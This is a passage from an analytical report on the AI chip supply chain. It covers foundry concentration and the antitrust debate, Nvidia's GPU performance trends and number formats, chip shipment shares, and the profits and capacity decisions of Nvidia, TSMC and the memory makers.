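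Achilles and colleagues report that TSMC had 58 per cent of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2023 and Samsung had 12 per cent. They attribute this concentration to exclusive deals, patent abuse and weak antitrust enforcement rather than economies of scale. As evidence, they point out that memory chips need similarly expensive factories but have a more competitive market. They want the government to support four independent leading-edge foundries and to make fabless companies use at least two suppliers.

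In November 2025, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, published a reply titled *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*. In it, Brian Albrecht, Geoffrey Manne, David Teece and Mario Zúñiga argue that companies must compete afresh at each node, so a company with a large market share has won only the latest round and must invest heavily to win the next, as Intel discovered when its 10 nm process was late. Teece has a professional stake in the argument because it relies on his own theory of how companies adapt to new technology. The consultancy BRG also promotes ICLE's paper as Teece's work.

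The Intel and AMD estimates support the complaint about prices much more than the complaint about innovation. In Goettler and Gordon's simulation, removing AMD raised the average price by half but made progress slightly faster. The simulation also undermines ICLE's argument, quoted from Teece and a co-author, that monopoly power is unlikely where innovative activity is high and that heavy research spending is a sign of competition. The monopolist spent twice as much on research as Intel and AMD together while charging far more, so heavy investment is poor evidence that a company lacks market power.

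Miao's findings only partly fit ICLE's account. ICLE (2026) warns that intervention would weaken the abilities "that let challengers leapfrog incumbents". Companies rarely leapfrog by skipping a node, but they can overtake the leader one node at a time, as TSMC did when Intel ran into trouble. A company that loses one round starts the next from behind, and one that loses several usually leaves for good, so it is mainly the few companies still close to the leader that get another chance to overtake it.

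ICLE also cites the turnover among the ten largest chip companies since 1980. That list includes memory makers and chip designers, so its turnover is weak evidence about whether a new company could challenge TSMC in manufacturing.

The Economic Liberties Project's explanation for the concentration also has gaps. Rising fab costs and quickly falling prices could lead to a few large foundries even without misconduct. Miao did not test whether exclusive deals made the problem worse, and Achilles and colleagues are reasonably concerned about Apple, which reportedly bought all of TSMC's 3 nm capacity for 2023. But memory is a weak example of healthy competition, because DRAM prices stopped falling around 2011, when three companies already dominated the market.

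### From PC processors to Nvidia and TSMC

Nvidia resembles Intel in some ways. Its accelerators last for years, so it has to keep making its new chips better than the ones it has already sold, even when its rivals are weak. Customers have also written much of their software for its chips, which gives it an advantage like the premium PC buyers would pay for Intel.

But the market for AI accelerators is growing much faster than the PC market was. About two-thirds of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, and most of those chips added to older ones rather than replacing them. Goettler and Gordon found that competition speeds up innovation in a similar situation, although companies expanding their data centres differ somewhat from people buying their first PC. AI developers also seem willing to pay a great deal for better performance, which is another reason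 to think competition speeds up innovation in AI chips.

Spillovers may also be weaker for AI chips. Intel and AMD had broad rights to use each other's patented technology, while Nvidia's competitors may find it harder to learn from its designs. In the model, somewhat weaker spillovers make competition more productive, but very weak ones lead the trailing company to give up. On balance, a strong rival seems more likely to speed up Nvidia than it was to speed up Intel. The 4.2 per cent figure describes PC processors under particular conditions and is not a forecast for AI chips.

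TSMC's situation is less like Intel's, because it sells manufacturing rather than a product that its customers keep using. Apple needs new wafers for every new phone, however well the old phones work. Old chips still affect TSMC indirectly, because Apple orders fewer wafers when people keep their phones longer. When Goettler and Gordon made chips wear out faster in their model, innovation fell more with two companies than with one, so being less affected by old chips doesn't necessarily mean that competition matters more to TSMC.

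Miao's model fits TSMC better. In it, the technological gap between companies matters more than the number of companies. Samsung and Intel can put pressure on TSMC while they are close enough to win its customers with their next node. A policy that kept four foundries in business would probably do little to speed up TSMC if two of them were several nodes behind.

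## Measurements of AI chips: how fast they improve and why

Price declines for PC processors and memory chips slowed in the 2010s, but Nvidia's data-centre GPUs kept improving faster than Moore's law. Their speed at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled about every 17 months since 2007. Much of this gain came from using numbers with fewer bits and from adding circuits designed for neural networks, and Nvidia cannot repeat some of those changes.

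### Why shorter numbers make chips faster

A chip stores each number in a number format, which sets how many bits (ones and zeros) the number takes up. A standard 32-bit number is accurate to about seven significant digits and a 16-bit number to about three, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits because rounding errors build up over many steps. Neural networks can work with far fewer, since each result combines many values and small errors tend to cancel out.

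Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. According to slides hosted by the Association for Computing Machinery, Nvidia's A100 accelerator performs 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Developers benefit only if their AI model still works with the less precise numbers. A trend line that switches number formats therefore reflects both better hardware and a change in the work the hardware does.

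### Eighteen years of Nvidia chips

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Kenneth Flamm, who found that price declines for Intel's processors had slowed, is a co-author. The team collected each chip's peak speed, memory, power rating and launch price, then fitted an exponential trend to each measure. They fitted separate trends using only the fastest chip from each year.

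| Measure | Doubling time, all chips | Doubling time, fastest chip each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 32-bit speed | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 64-bit speed | 2.1 to 3.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Memory capacity | 3.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Launch price | 5.0 years | 3.4 years |
| Power | 15 years | 8.5 years |

Memory bandwidth is how much data can move between memory and the processor each second. The range for 64-bit speed arises because Nvidia gives some chips many 64-bit circuits and others very few.

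The fastest chips improved more quickly than chips overall, but their prices also rose more quickly. Across all chips, 16-bit speed per dollar rose by 41 per cent a year. For the fastest chips, gains per dollar were two to three percentage points lower.

These speeds are peaks from Nvidia's documents, and a chip can sustain them only briefly before it overheats. Launch prices are also uncertain, because large customers negotiate their own deals and because Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find prices for about a third of the chips.

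A smooth trend also obscures one very large jump. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the study uses their 32-bit speed for earlier years. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply grids of numbers at once, to its V100 chip, and peak 16-bit speed rose from 21 trillion to 125 trillion operations per second in a single generation. From the V100 to the B200 of 2024, 16-bit speed grew by about 51 per cent a year, compared with a long-run trend of 69 per cent a year for the fastest chips.

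### Why estimates per dollar differ

Epoch AI's earlier studies found that 16-bit speed per dollar rose by 30 per cent a year, compared with the 41 per cent found by Del Sozzo and colleagues, who attribute the gap to two of Epoch AI's choices. Epoch AI included about 170 devices, some of them seldom used, and it tracked Tensor Cores separately from ordinary circuits, so its growth rate left out the gain from moving to Tensor Cores. The disagreement over speed per chip has mostly gone. Epoch AI now estimates growth of about 60 per cent a year since 2015, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62 per cent for all Nvidia's data-centre chips.

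A third estimate comes from research on whether companies should store AI-generated images or regenerate them when needed. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of 16-bit computing falls by 30 per cent a year. When they measured each chip at the shortest number format it supports, the fall was 41 per cent. A 30 per cent fall in cost is a 43 per cent gain in computing per dollar, because each dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.7 times as much.

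| Estimate | Yearly gain per dollar | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since the early 2010s | 32% | Many kinds of AI chip |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 41% | Nvidia data-centre GPUs at 16 bits, without adjusting for inflation |
| Zheng and colleagues, 16-bit | 43% | Data-centre GPUs in Epoch AI's dataset |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 49% | The average dollar spent on AI chips, adjusted for inflation |
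| Zheng and colleagues, lowest precision | 69% | The same GPUs, each at its shortest number format |

The 16-bit figure from Zheng and colleagues depends heavily on one old chip, the P100 of 2016, which was the last flagship without Tensor Cores. They put the cost of a trillion 16-bit operations per second at $92 for the V100 and $16 for the B200, a fall of only 22 per cent a year. The P100 cost about $270 by the same measure, and starting with it, one year earlier, raises the fall to 30 per cent a year.

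Number formats probably also explain why Epoch AI found that the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100. At 16 bits, the H100 is about 47 times as fast as the P100 and six times as expensive, so it performs only about eight times as much computation per dollar.

The estimate of 49 per cent covers only a few years. Epoch AI reports that the performance an average dollar bought hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A period that ends just after such a switch will show unusually fast progress. The prices of the V100 and B200 suggest an underlying gain in 16-bit performance per dollar of closer to 28 per cent a year since 2017.

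### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia's own figures are much higher. "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the claim that AI chips more than double in speed every year. The company's chief scientist, William Dally, explained where the gains came from in NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), which compares the K20X of 2012 with the H100:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (specialised instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000.

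The number formats shrank from 32 bits to 8. Halving the number of bits twice would normally make a chip about four times as fast, but Nvidia attributes a 16-fold speedup to the change. A multiplying circuit also becomes roughly 16 times smaller, because its area grows with the square of the number of bits. How much of the improvement to attribute to number formats rather than other design changes is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

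Specialised instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic each time the chip fetches and decodes an instruction and collects the numbers it needs. Suppose this overhead uses 20 units of energy, and multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third uses one. A chip that does these operations one at a time uses 21 units for each. The first Tensor Cores did 64 at once by multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers and adding a third. Spread over 64 operations, the overhead adds only about 0.3 units to each, for a total of 1.3, so removing the rest of it would save little more.

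Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's version, introduced in 2020, doubles peak speed if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Developers have to force a model's values into that pattern, and many models do not use it.

The table compares Nvidia's headline speeds with ordinary 16-bit speeds, in trillions of operations per second. The K20X had no 16-bit circuits, so the table uses its 32-bit speed instead.

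| Chip | Year | Headline speed | Basis of the headline | Ordinary 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 4 | 32-bit | 4 |
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 16-bit | 21 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16-bit | 125 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 8-bit with sparsity | 312 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 8-bit with sparsity | about 1,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | 4-bit with sparsity | 2,250 |

Over twelve years the headline speed rose about 5,000-fold, while the 16-bit speed rose about 570-fold, or 70 per cent a year.

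Nvidia's breakdown probably understates the contribution of TSMC, which manufactures its chips. In the breakdown, moving from a 28 nm process to a 5 nm one accounts for a factor of only 2.5, yet the H100 has about 80 billion transistors and the K20X had about 7 billion. Tensor Cores take up space, and TSMC's smaller transistors made room for them. Each company's work would have been much less useful without the other's, so no breakdown can divide the credit exactly.

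### What Blackwell and Rubin added

A later version of the slides, published by the National Academies, extends the comparison to the B200, the first main Blackwell chip. The factor for number formats doubles to 32 because the B200 can use 4-bit numbers. The manufacturing factor rises from 2.5 to 3, and the slides add a factor of 2 for silicon area because the B200 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. The factors for instructions and sparsity do not change.

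Almost all of the fivefold gain in speed from the H100 to the B200 came from using half as many bits for each number and twice as much silicon. In 16-bit calculations, each of the B200's two pieces of silicon is only about 12 per cent faster than an H100.

| Source of the gain | Factor, 2012–2024 | Main contributors | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 32 | Nvidia and AI researchers | Very little below 4 bits |
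| Specialised instructions | 12.5 | Nvidia | Little, because most of the overhead has gone |
| Manufacturing process | 3 | TSMC and its suppliers | Some, at a slower pace |
| Sparsity | 2 | Nvidia | Only if models work with more zeros |
| More silicon per chip | 2 | Nvidia and TSMC | Yes, but each extra piece adds cost |

A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's chips were already about that large. Adding a second piece of silicon makes a package faster without making each calculation much cheaper, because TSMC has to manufacture both pieces.

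Nvidia made room for faster 4-bit arithmetic on its B300, released in 2025, by removing most of the 64-bit circuits that scientists use. The chip's peak speed is 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, a ratio of about three instead of the usual two. Its 8-bit speed is no higher than the B200's, and AMD's best GPU of 2025 is about 63 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia can remove those circuits only once, but the trade was worthwhile because AI companies now buy far more of these chips than scientific laboratories do.

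Nvidia has recently begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, though Epoch AI had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, calculates that Rubin's low-precision speed is at least 56 times the A100's. This probably compares 4-bit numbers on Rubin with 8-bit numbers on the A100, in which case the shorter numbers account for a factor of two of the increase.

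### Memory has improved more slowly

A processor can spend most of its time waiting for data. For example, an A100 chip can hold a language model of 30 billion 16-bit values, which take up 60 gigabytes. To produce each new piece of text for a single user, the chip has to read every value from memory, which takes about 30 milliseconds at two terabytes per second, while the arithmetic takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Serving many users at once reduces this waiting, because the chip can read each value once and use it for all of them.

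Memory makers have eased this problem with high-bandwidth memory. When Nvidia adopted it in 2016, the highest bandwidth among its data-centre chips rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. Since then, the bandwidth of chips with this memory has grown by about 27 per cent a year, roughly twice as fast as that of chips with ordinary graphics memory. But higher prices have offset most of the improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth per dollar rose by only 8 per cent a year and memory capacity per dollar by 9 per cent.

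Over the long run, counting only calculations overstates progress for work that depends on memory, but recently it has understated it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises a new index that also counts memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculations grew 2.6-fold.

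### How games paid for AI's first chips

Most of the ideas behind modern neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that they took decades to succeed largely because the available hardware was unsuited to them. Ordinary processors ran instructions one at a time and spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them.

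GPUs had that market because video game players kept buying new cards to get better graphics. In the financial year ending January 2016, Nvidia still earned $2.8 billion of its $5 billion revenue from games, and only $339 million from data centres.

GPUs are far better than ordinary processors for training neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. Hooker gives the example of a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

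Early researchers who wanted to use GPUs had to express their calculations as graphics operations. In 2006 Nvidia redesigned its GPUs around identical, flexible cores and announced CUDA, software for programming them directly. It later added cuDNN, a library of fast, ready-made routines for neural networks. CUDA also ran on gaming cards, so a student could start with hardware that cost a few hundred dollars. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks in 2012, was trained on two gaming cards.

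Nvidia's CUDA software now protects the company from competitors. In 2017 Nvidia's best data-centre GPU was about five times as fast as AMD's at 16-bit arithmetic. By 2025 AMD's was 12 per cent faster and had slightly more memory, though it used 27 per cent more power. Yet in the last quarter of that year AMD shipped only about 8 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, so a rival seems to need more than an equally fast chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of Nvidia's success to CUDA, which they consider more efficient and better supported than AMD's equivalent, ROCm. They did not test the software, and Nvidia's equipment for linking thousands of chips may also matter.

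### Why Google built its own chip

Google designed its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) to save money on its own computing, not to sell chips. According to Norman Jouppi and other Google engineers, the company projected in 2013 that its data centres would need twice as much computing power if people spent three minutes a day using voice search, which recognised speech with neural networks. Meeting that demand with ordinary processors would have been very expensive. The engineers aimed for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU and had a chip in use by 2015.

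Google's first TPU only ran trained networks. It used 8-bit numbers and a large grid of multipliers, and didn't need a GPU's graphics hardware. Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores two years later. The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to Google, a customer that had become a rival, though its other AI customers were reason enough to build them.

Google still relies on other companies to produce the TPU. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the overall architecture, and the American chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical layout and orders the chips from TSMC. Google pays Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's. TPUs had helped make Google the largest owner of AI computing power by the end of 2025. Google also sells them to other companies, and SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reports that Anthropic will use at least a million.

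Other large buyers are now having their own chips designed too. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are also increasing. A company with enough computing work can justify designing a chip even if it never sells one, so Nvidia faces competition from its customers as well as from AMD.

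### The hardware lottery

Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Neural networks struggled for decades because they didn't suit the available hardware, then succeeded when researchers adopted gaming chips. Their success could now make it harder for other ideas to compete.

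For commercial reasons, chip designers concentrated on calculations that existing products already used, above all multiplying grids of numbers. When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically took two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and was worth making only if customers would need it for more than three years. AI methods that needed different calculations ran slowly on these chips, so researchers struggled to show that the methods worked, and without that evidence no company had a reason to build a chip for them.

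Hooker's main recent example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects more reliably from different angles. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. In 2019, Google researchers Paul Barham and Michael Isard described how hard it was to train one on these chips.

Capsule networks might have failed on any hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that there is little evidence about what would have happened with different chips. In her essay, she also questioned whether making neural networks larger would keep improving them. Since then, larger training runs have continued to produce more capable models, which weakens the case that the industry chose badly. But this progress does not show that the alternatives were worse, because none has received comparable investment.

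Researchers still depend heavily on Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4* (2025) counted the AI chips named in research papers and found that Nvidia's accounted for nearly 90 per cent of mentions in 2025, down from 94 per cent in 2023. TPUs and other custom chips come from other suppliers, but they mostly speed up the same kind of arithmetic. Commercial demand has therefore made mainstream AI research much cheaper, but not research on ideas that need a different kind of chip.

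### Who supplies AI computing power

Voronoi's *Ranked* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its peak 8-bit speed:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Google's shipments have since grown rapidly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That is twice the figure for the previous quarter and about twice Google's figure for the end of 2025. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months, so if that trend continued, Google's share was still a little over a fifth.

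These shares are approximate because most designers do not publish sales figures. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Measuring at 8 bits leaves out the B300's extra speed at 4 bits, so a 4-bit measure would probably give Nvidia a larger share.

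## Company accounts: who pays for AI hardware and what limits its supply

In 2026, customers wanted more AI chips than the industry could make. Company accounts show that Nvidia kept more of the buyers' spending as profit than any other supplier. The decision to build more factories lay mainly with TSMC and the memory makers, which would lose heavily if demand fell.

### Where the money ends up

AI developers get their money from customers and investors. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. The two companies spend much of their money renting computing power from hyperscalers.

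Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft had combined capital expenditure of about $410 billion in 2025. They paid for it largely with profits from older businesses such as advertising and office software. Early in 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Together, these three had spent just under $300 billion in 2025.

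Much of this money goes to Nvidia. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Of every $100 in sales, it spent about $25 on making its products and $8 on research and other running costs, and kept the other $67 as operating profit.

The table compares companies at different stages of the supply chain, using their results for 2025. Nvidia's financial year ended in January 2026 and Micron's in August 2025.

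| Company | Main product | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit ($ billion) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI models | about 13 | loss | – |
| Nvidia | AI accelerators | 216 | 130 | 60% |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | 122 | 62 | 51% |
| SK Hynix | Memory | 68 | 33 | 49% |
| Micron | Memory | 37 | 10 | 26% |
| ASML | Lithography machines | 37 | 13 | 35% |

Nvidia made more operating profit than the other four suppliers combined. These figures cover each company's whole business, including phone processors at TSMC and ordinary memory at SK Hynix and Micron. Almost everything Nvidia sells is for AI, so the comparison understates Nvidia's share of AI profit.

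ASML earns a lower margin than Nvidia despite its monopoly on EUV machines. It sells them to a few very large customers, spends heavily on research and also makes older types of machine that face competition. In January 2026 it forecast sales growth of 4 to 19 per cent for the year, far slower than the growth in spending on AI chips.

### TSMC's results in October 2026

TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, 41 per cent more than a year earlier. The company raised its forecast of full-year sales growth to 44 per cent in dollar terms but kept its capital expenditure budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

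TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4 per cent, and the company forecast about 66 per cent for the fourth quarter. The slight decline came from starting 2 nm production and from higher costs at fabs outside Taiwan, according to the transcript of its October conference call in 张's *台积电法说会*. TSMC expects the overseas fabs to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its margin over the next few years.

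Reports of the call differ on whether the shortage will worsen in 2027. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC expects supply to be even tighter than in 2026. But *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, could not say whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded. Both reports imply that the shortage will last well into 2027.

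TSMC is expanding quickly by its own standards. It has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants under construction, and plans to more than double its capacity for 2 nm chips in 2027. Its total capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9 per cent a year, but that is a poor measure of the supply of AI chips. For example, TSMC is also converting equipment from 5 nm to 3 nm production, which increases the supply of advanced chips without producing more wafers in total.

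In October 2025, TSMC expected its revenue to keep growing faster than its capital expenditure, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's call. But its 2026 budget raises capital expenditure by about 50 per cent from $40.9 billion in 2025, slightly more than the forecast growth in sales. Even so, TSMC is spending about 35 per cent of its revenue on expansion, compared with more than half in 2021.

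### Why a supplier with too many orders still holds back

Fabs take years to build. The additional 3 nm fab in Taiwan that TSMC announced in October 2026 should start volume production in the first half of 2028. In Arizona, TSMC has finished the building for its second fab but does not expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027. A company that waits to be sure of demand will therefore miss part of a boom, but building early carries the risk of opening in a slump. For example, TSMC invested a record $36 billion in 2022, and its revenue fell by 9 per cent in 2023.

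Because idle fabs are so expensive, TSMC needs to be fairly confident that customers will use new capacity. Its customers would accept much worse odds. Suppose new capacity costs the foundry $100 million. If customers need it, it earns the foundry $250 million over its life, before that cost, and earns the chip designer $500 million; otherwise it earns nothing. The foundry should build only if there is more than a 40 per cent chance that customers will need it. If the designer pays a non-refundable $60 million towards the cost, the foundry can accept a chance as low as 16 per cent.

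| Chance that customers need the capacity | Foundry's expected profit, no prepayment | Foundry's expected profit, with prepayment | Designer's expected profit after prepaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $50 million | $110 million | $240 million |
| 30% | –$25 million | $35 million | $90 million |
| 20% | –$50 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| 10% | –$75 million | –$15 million | –$10 million |

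If the chance is 20 per cent, the foundry would refuse to build alone, but both companies would gain if the designer prepaid. Such caution can be sensible for the foundry and still leave the world with fewer AI chips than buyers would pay for.

A dominant supplier has another reason to build slowly, because scarcity helps keep its prices high. Supply-chain sources quoted in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly on the October call. But Wei said he had no intention of leaving business to others. TSMC also reported a shortage of manufacturing equipment, so it may have kept its 2026 budget unchanged partly because suppliers could not deliver more machines. We cannot tell from the accounts how much each reason mattered.

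TSMC can also approve spending without committing to a fast schedule. EconoTimes' *TSMC's 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026) explains that the board's approvals cover several years of construction and equipment, so they are not a spending target for 2026. When analysts asked in July about investing an extra $100 billion in Arizona, TSMC said the timing would depend on the market and its customers, according to statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

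### How reliable the demand forecasts are

TSMC said in October that it had seen no sign of weaker demand. Auditors check TSMC's revenue and capital expenditure, but this claim rests on customers' plans, which customers have a reason to exaggerate in a shortage. A company that needs 700 wafers and expects to receive 70 per cent of its order will ask for 1,000, then drop the extra 300 once supply improves.

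TSMC tries to guard against this by consulting its customers' own customers and considering their finances. It has also sent teams to the United States to check whether data centres are being built and will have electricity. These checks make its assessment more credible than a total of orders, but they do not show whether the finished data centres will make a profit.

Forecasts from companies that sell the chips call for more caution. In November 2025 Nvidia predicted that spending on AI infrastructure would reach trillions of dollars by 2030, according to Goldman's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets* (2025). But Nvidia's sales depend on customers believing that their rivals will keep buying. Moore's predictions at Intel had the same weakness, although they were often roughly right.

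### Why TSMC is waiting until 2030 for High-NA EUV

Intel already uses ASML's High-NA EUV machines in volume production, but TSMC plans to wait until 2030. Wei told shareholders in June that TSMC has bought machines for research, according to TechNews' *台積電股東會》魏哲家：台積電已購入 High-NA EUV 進行研發，只是暫不投入量產* (2026).

For TSMC, the case for High-NA EUV machines depends mainly on whether they lower the cost of a finished wafer. A High-NA machine prints finer lines in one exposure but reportedly costs about €350 million, compared with around €200 million for an ordinary EUV machine. Suppose one round of ordinary EUV patterning costs $90 per wafer and one round with High-NA costs $200. High-NA is then more expensive for a layer that needs two ordinary rounds ($180) but cheaper for one that needs three ($270). The new machine becomes worthwhile only when enough layers need the finer lines, or when its cost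 falls.

High-NA also has a drawback for large AI chips. Its optics reduce the pattern more in one direction than in the other, so each exposure covers about 4.3 square centimetres, half the usual area. Nvidia's largest pieces of silicon measure about eight square centimetres, so TSMC would have to print each one in two exposures and align them very precisely.

Larger photomasks would remove this problem. ASML and TSMC plan to replace the standard 6-inch mask with a 12-inch one, according to *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers on the clock* (Huang, 2026). The two companies aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and the full system ready for advanced manufacturing by 2033. Mask makers and other suppliers will also have to change their equipment.

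When an analyst asked whether TSMC was falling behind, Wei replied that High-NA would be mature by 2030 and cheap enough for volume production. TSMC can wait because its customers have few alternatives. Its decision probably slows the development of High-NA, since ASML will sell fewer machines and learn less from seeing them in heavy use. It is much less clear that the decision slows progress in chips. TSMC plans to begin volume production at its next major node, A14, in 2028, two years before it adopts High-NA, and it overtook Intel even though it made its first 7 nm chips without EUV.

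### Memory makers and the last slump

Memory makers have even more reason to fear overbuilding. SK Hynix's operating profit fell by 87 per cent, from 20.8 trillion won in 2018 to 2.7 trillion in 2019. After another boom, it lost 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) in 2023, and Samsung's chip division lost almost twice as much. Both companies cut production, and they were still recovering from having built too much when AI developers began ordering large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

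By the end of 2025, memory had become one of the most profitable parts of the supply chain. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 58 per cent in the last quarter of that year, higher than TSMC's 54 per cent. In December, Micron said it had agreed prices and volumes for all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it could make in 2026, and that it could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from several important customers.

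Making more HBM leaves less capacity for other memory. Micron estimates that HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. For example, a wafer might hold either 300 units of ordinary DRAM or 100 units of HBM. If ordinary DRAM sells for $10 a unit, the wafer brings in $3,000, so HBM has to sell for at least $30 a unit to match that, plus the cost of stacking the chips. If the price of ordinary DRAM doubles, that $30 minimum rises to $60.

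In 2026, manufacturers moved so much capacity to HBM that ordinary memory became scarce, and its contract prices rose by more than half in the first quarter alone. The higher prices then made it less attractive to move more capacity to HBM. Phone and PC makers also had to pay more, and Wei said in October that higher component prices were still hurting sales of consumer products.

New fabs will ease the memory shortage only slowly. Micron expects its first new fab in Idaho to begin producing wafers in 2027, and Samsung plans to open another large plant in South Korea in 2028. High profits have persuaded memory makers to expand, but they committed to much of this capacity only after the shortage had begun. Long contracts reduce their risk, provided customers honour them when prices fall.

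### What buyers do to get more chips

Nvidia pays suppliers early and commits to future purchases. In January 2024 it had about $5 billion of prepayments for supply and capacity on its books. Its commitments to suppliers have since grown much larger, rising from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The $390 billion equals more than three years of production costs at the latest quarter's rate.

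These promises move some of the risk of overbuilding from the suppliers to Nvidia and make it harder for smaller chip designers to get capacity. Some arrangements may be less binding than a contract, though. Elon Musk said in November that many of Nvidia's supply deals were handshake agreements with Jensen Huang, according to *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (Tangermann, 2026). Musk did not provide evidence, and his companies compete with Nvidia's other customers for chips.

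Hyperscalers can reduce Nvidia's bargaining power by designing their own accelerators. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and one company needs 500,000 of them a year, at a cost of $20 billion. The company could instead design a chip that does two-thirds as much work and use 750,000 of them. If each costs $15,000, including a design partner's profit, and the company spends $2 billion a year on its own engineers, the total is $13.25 billion. Nvidia would have to cut its price to $26,500 to match that. Extra electricity and data-centre space would reduce the saving, but the company could still use even a mediocre in-house chip to negotiate a discount.

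Nvidia's accounts do not yet show much effect from this pressure. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter to October, up from 73.4 per cent a year earlier. It expects 71 or 72 per cent in the next quarter, but higher memory prices or the cost of launching its Rubin chips could explain a fall of that size.

Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers were $60.1 billion in the quarter to October, about 70 per cent more than a year earlier. Its sales to all other data-centre customers almost tripled over that year, to $47.5 billion. Nvidia therefore has a strong interest in helping companies that do not design their own chips.

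In-house chips weaken Nvidia's hold on profits but do not add manufacturing capacity, because most of them need the same TSMC fabs and the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Terafab, a chip-making project started by Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, could add capacity, because a customer that pays for its own fab takes on the risk that made TSMC cautious about expanding.

Running an advanced fab is much harder than paying for one, and Terafab has been negotiating with TSMC. Wei said they were considering several ways of working together, but that TSMC would have to operate any fab involved. A deal could give TSMC extra capacity at less financial risk and keep a possible competitor dependent on its skills. The two sides had not reached an agreement by the October call, so the project's main effect so far may have been to strengthen Musk's companies' position in the talks.

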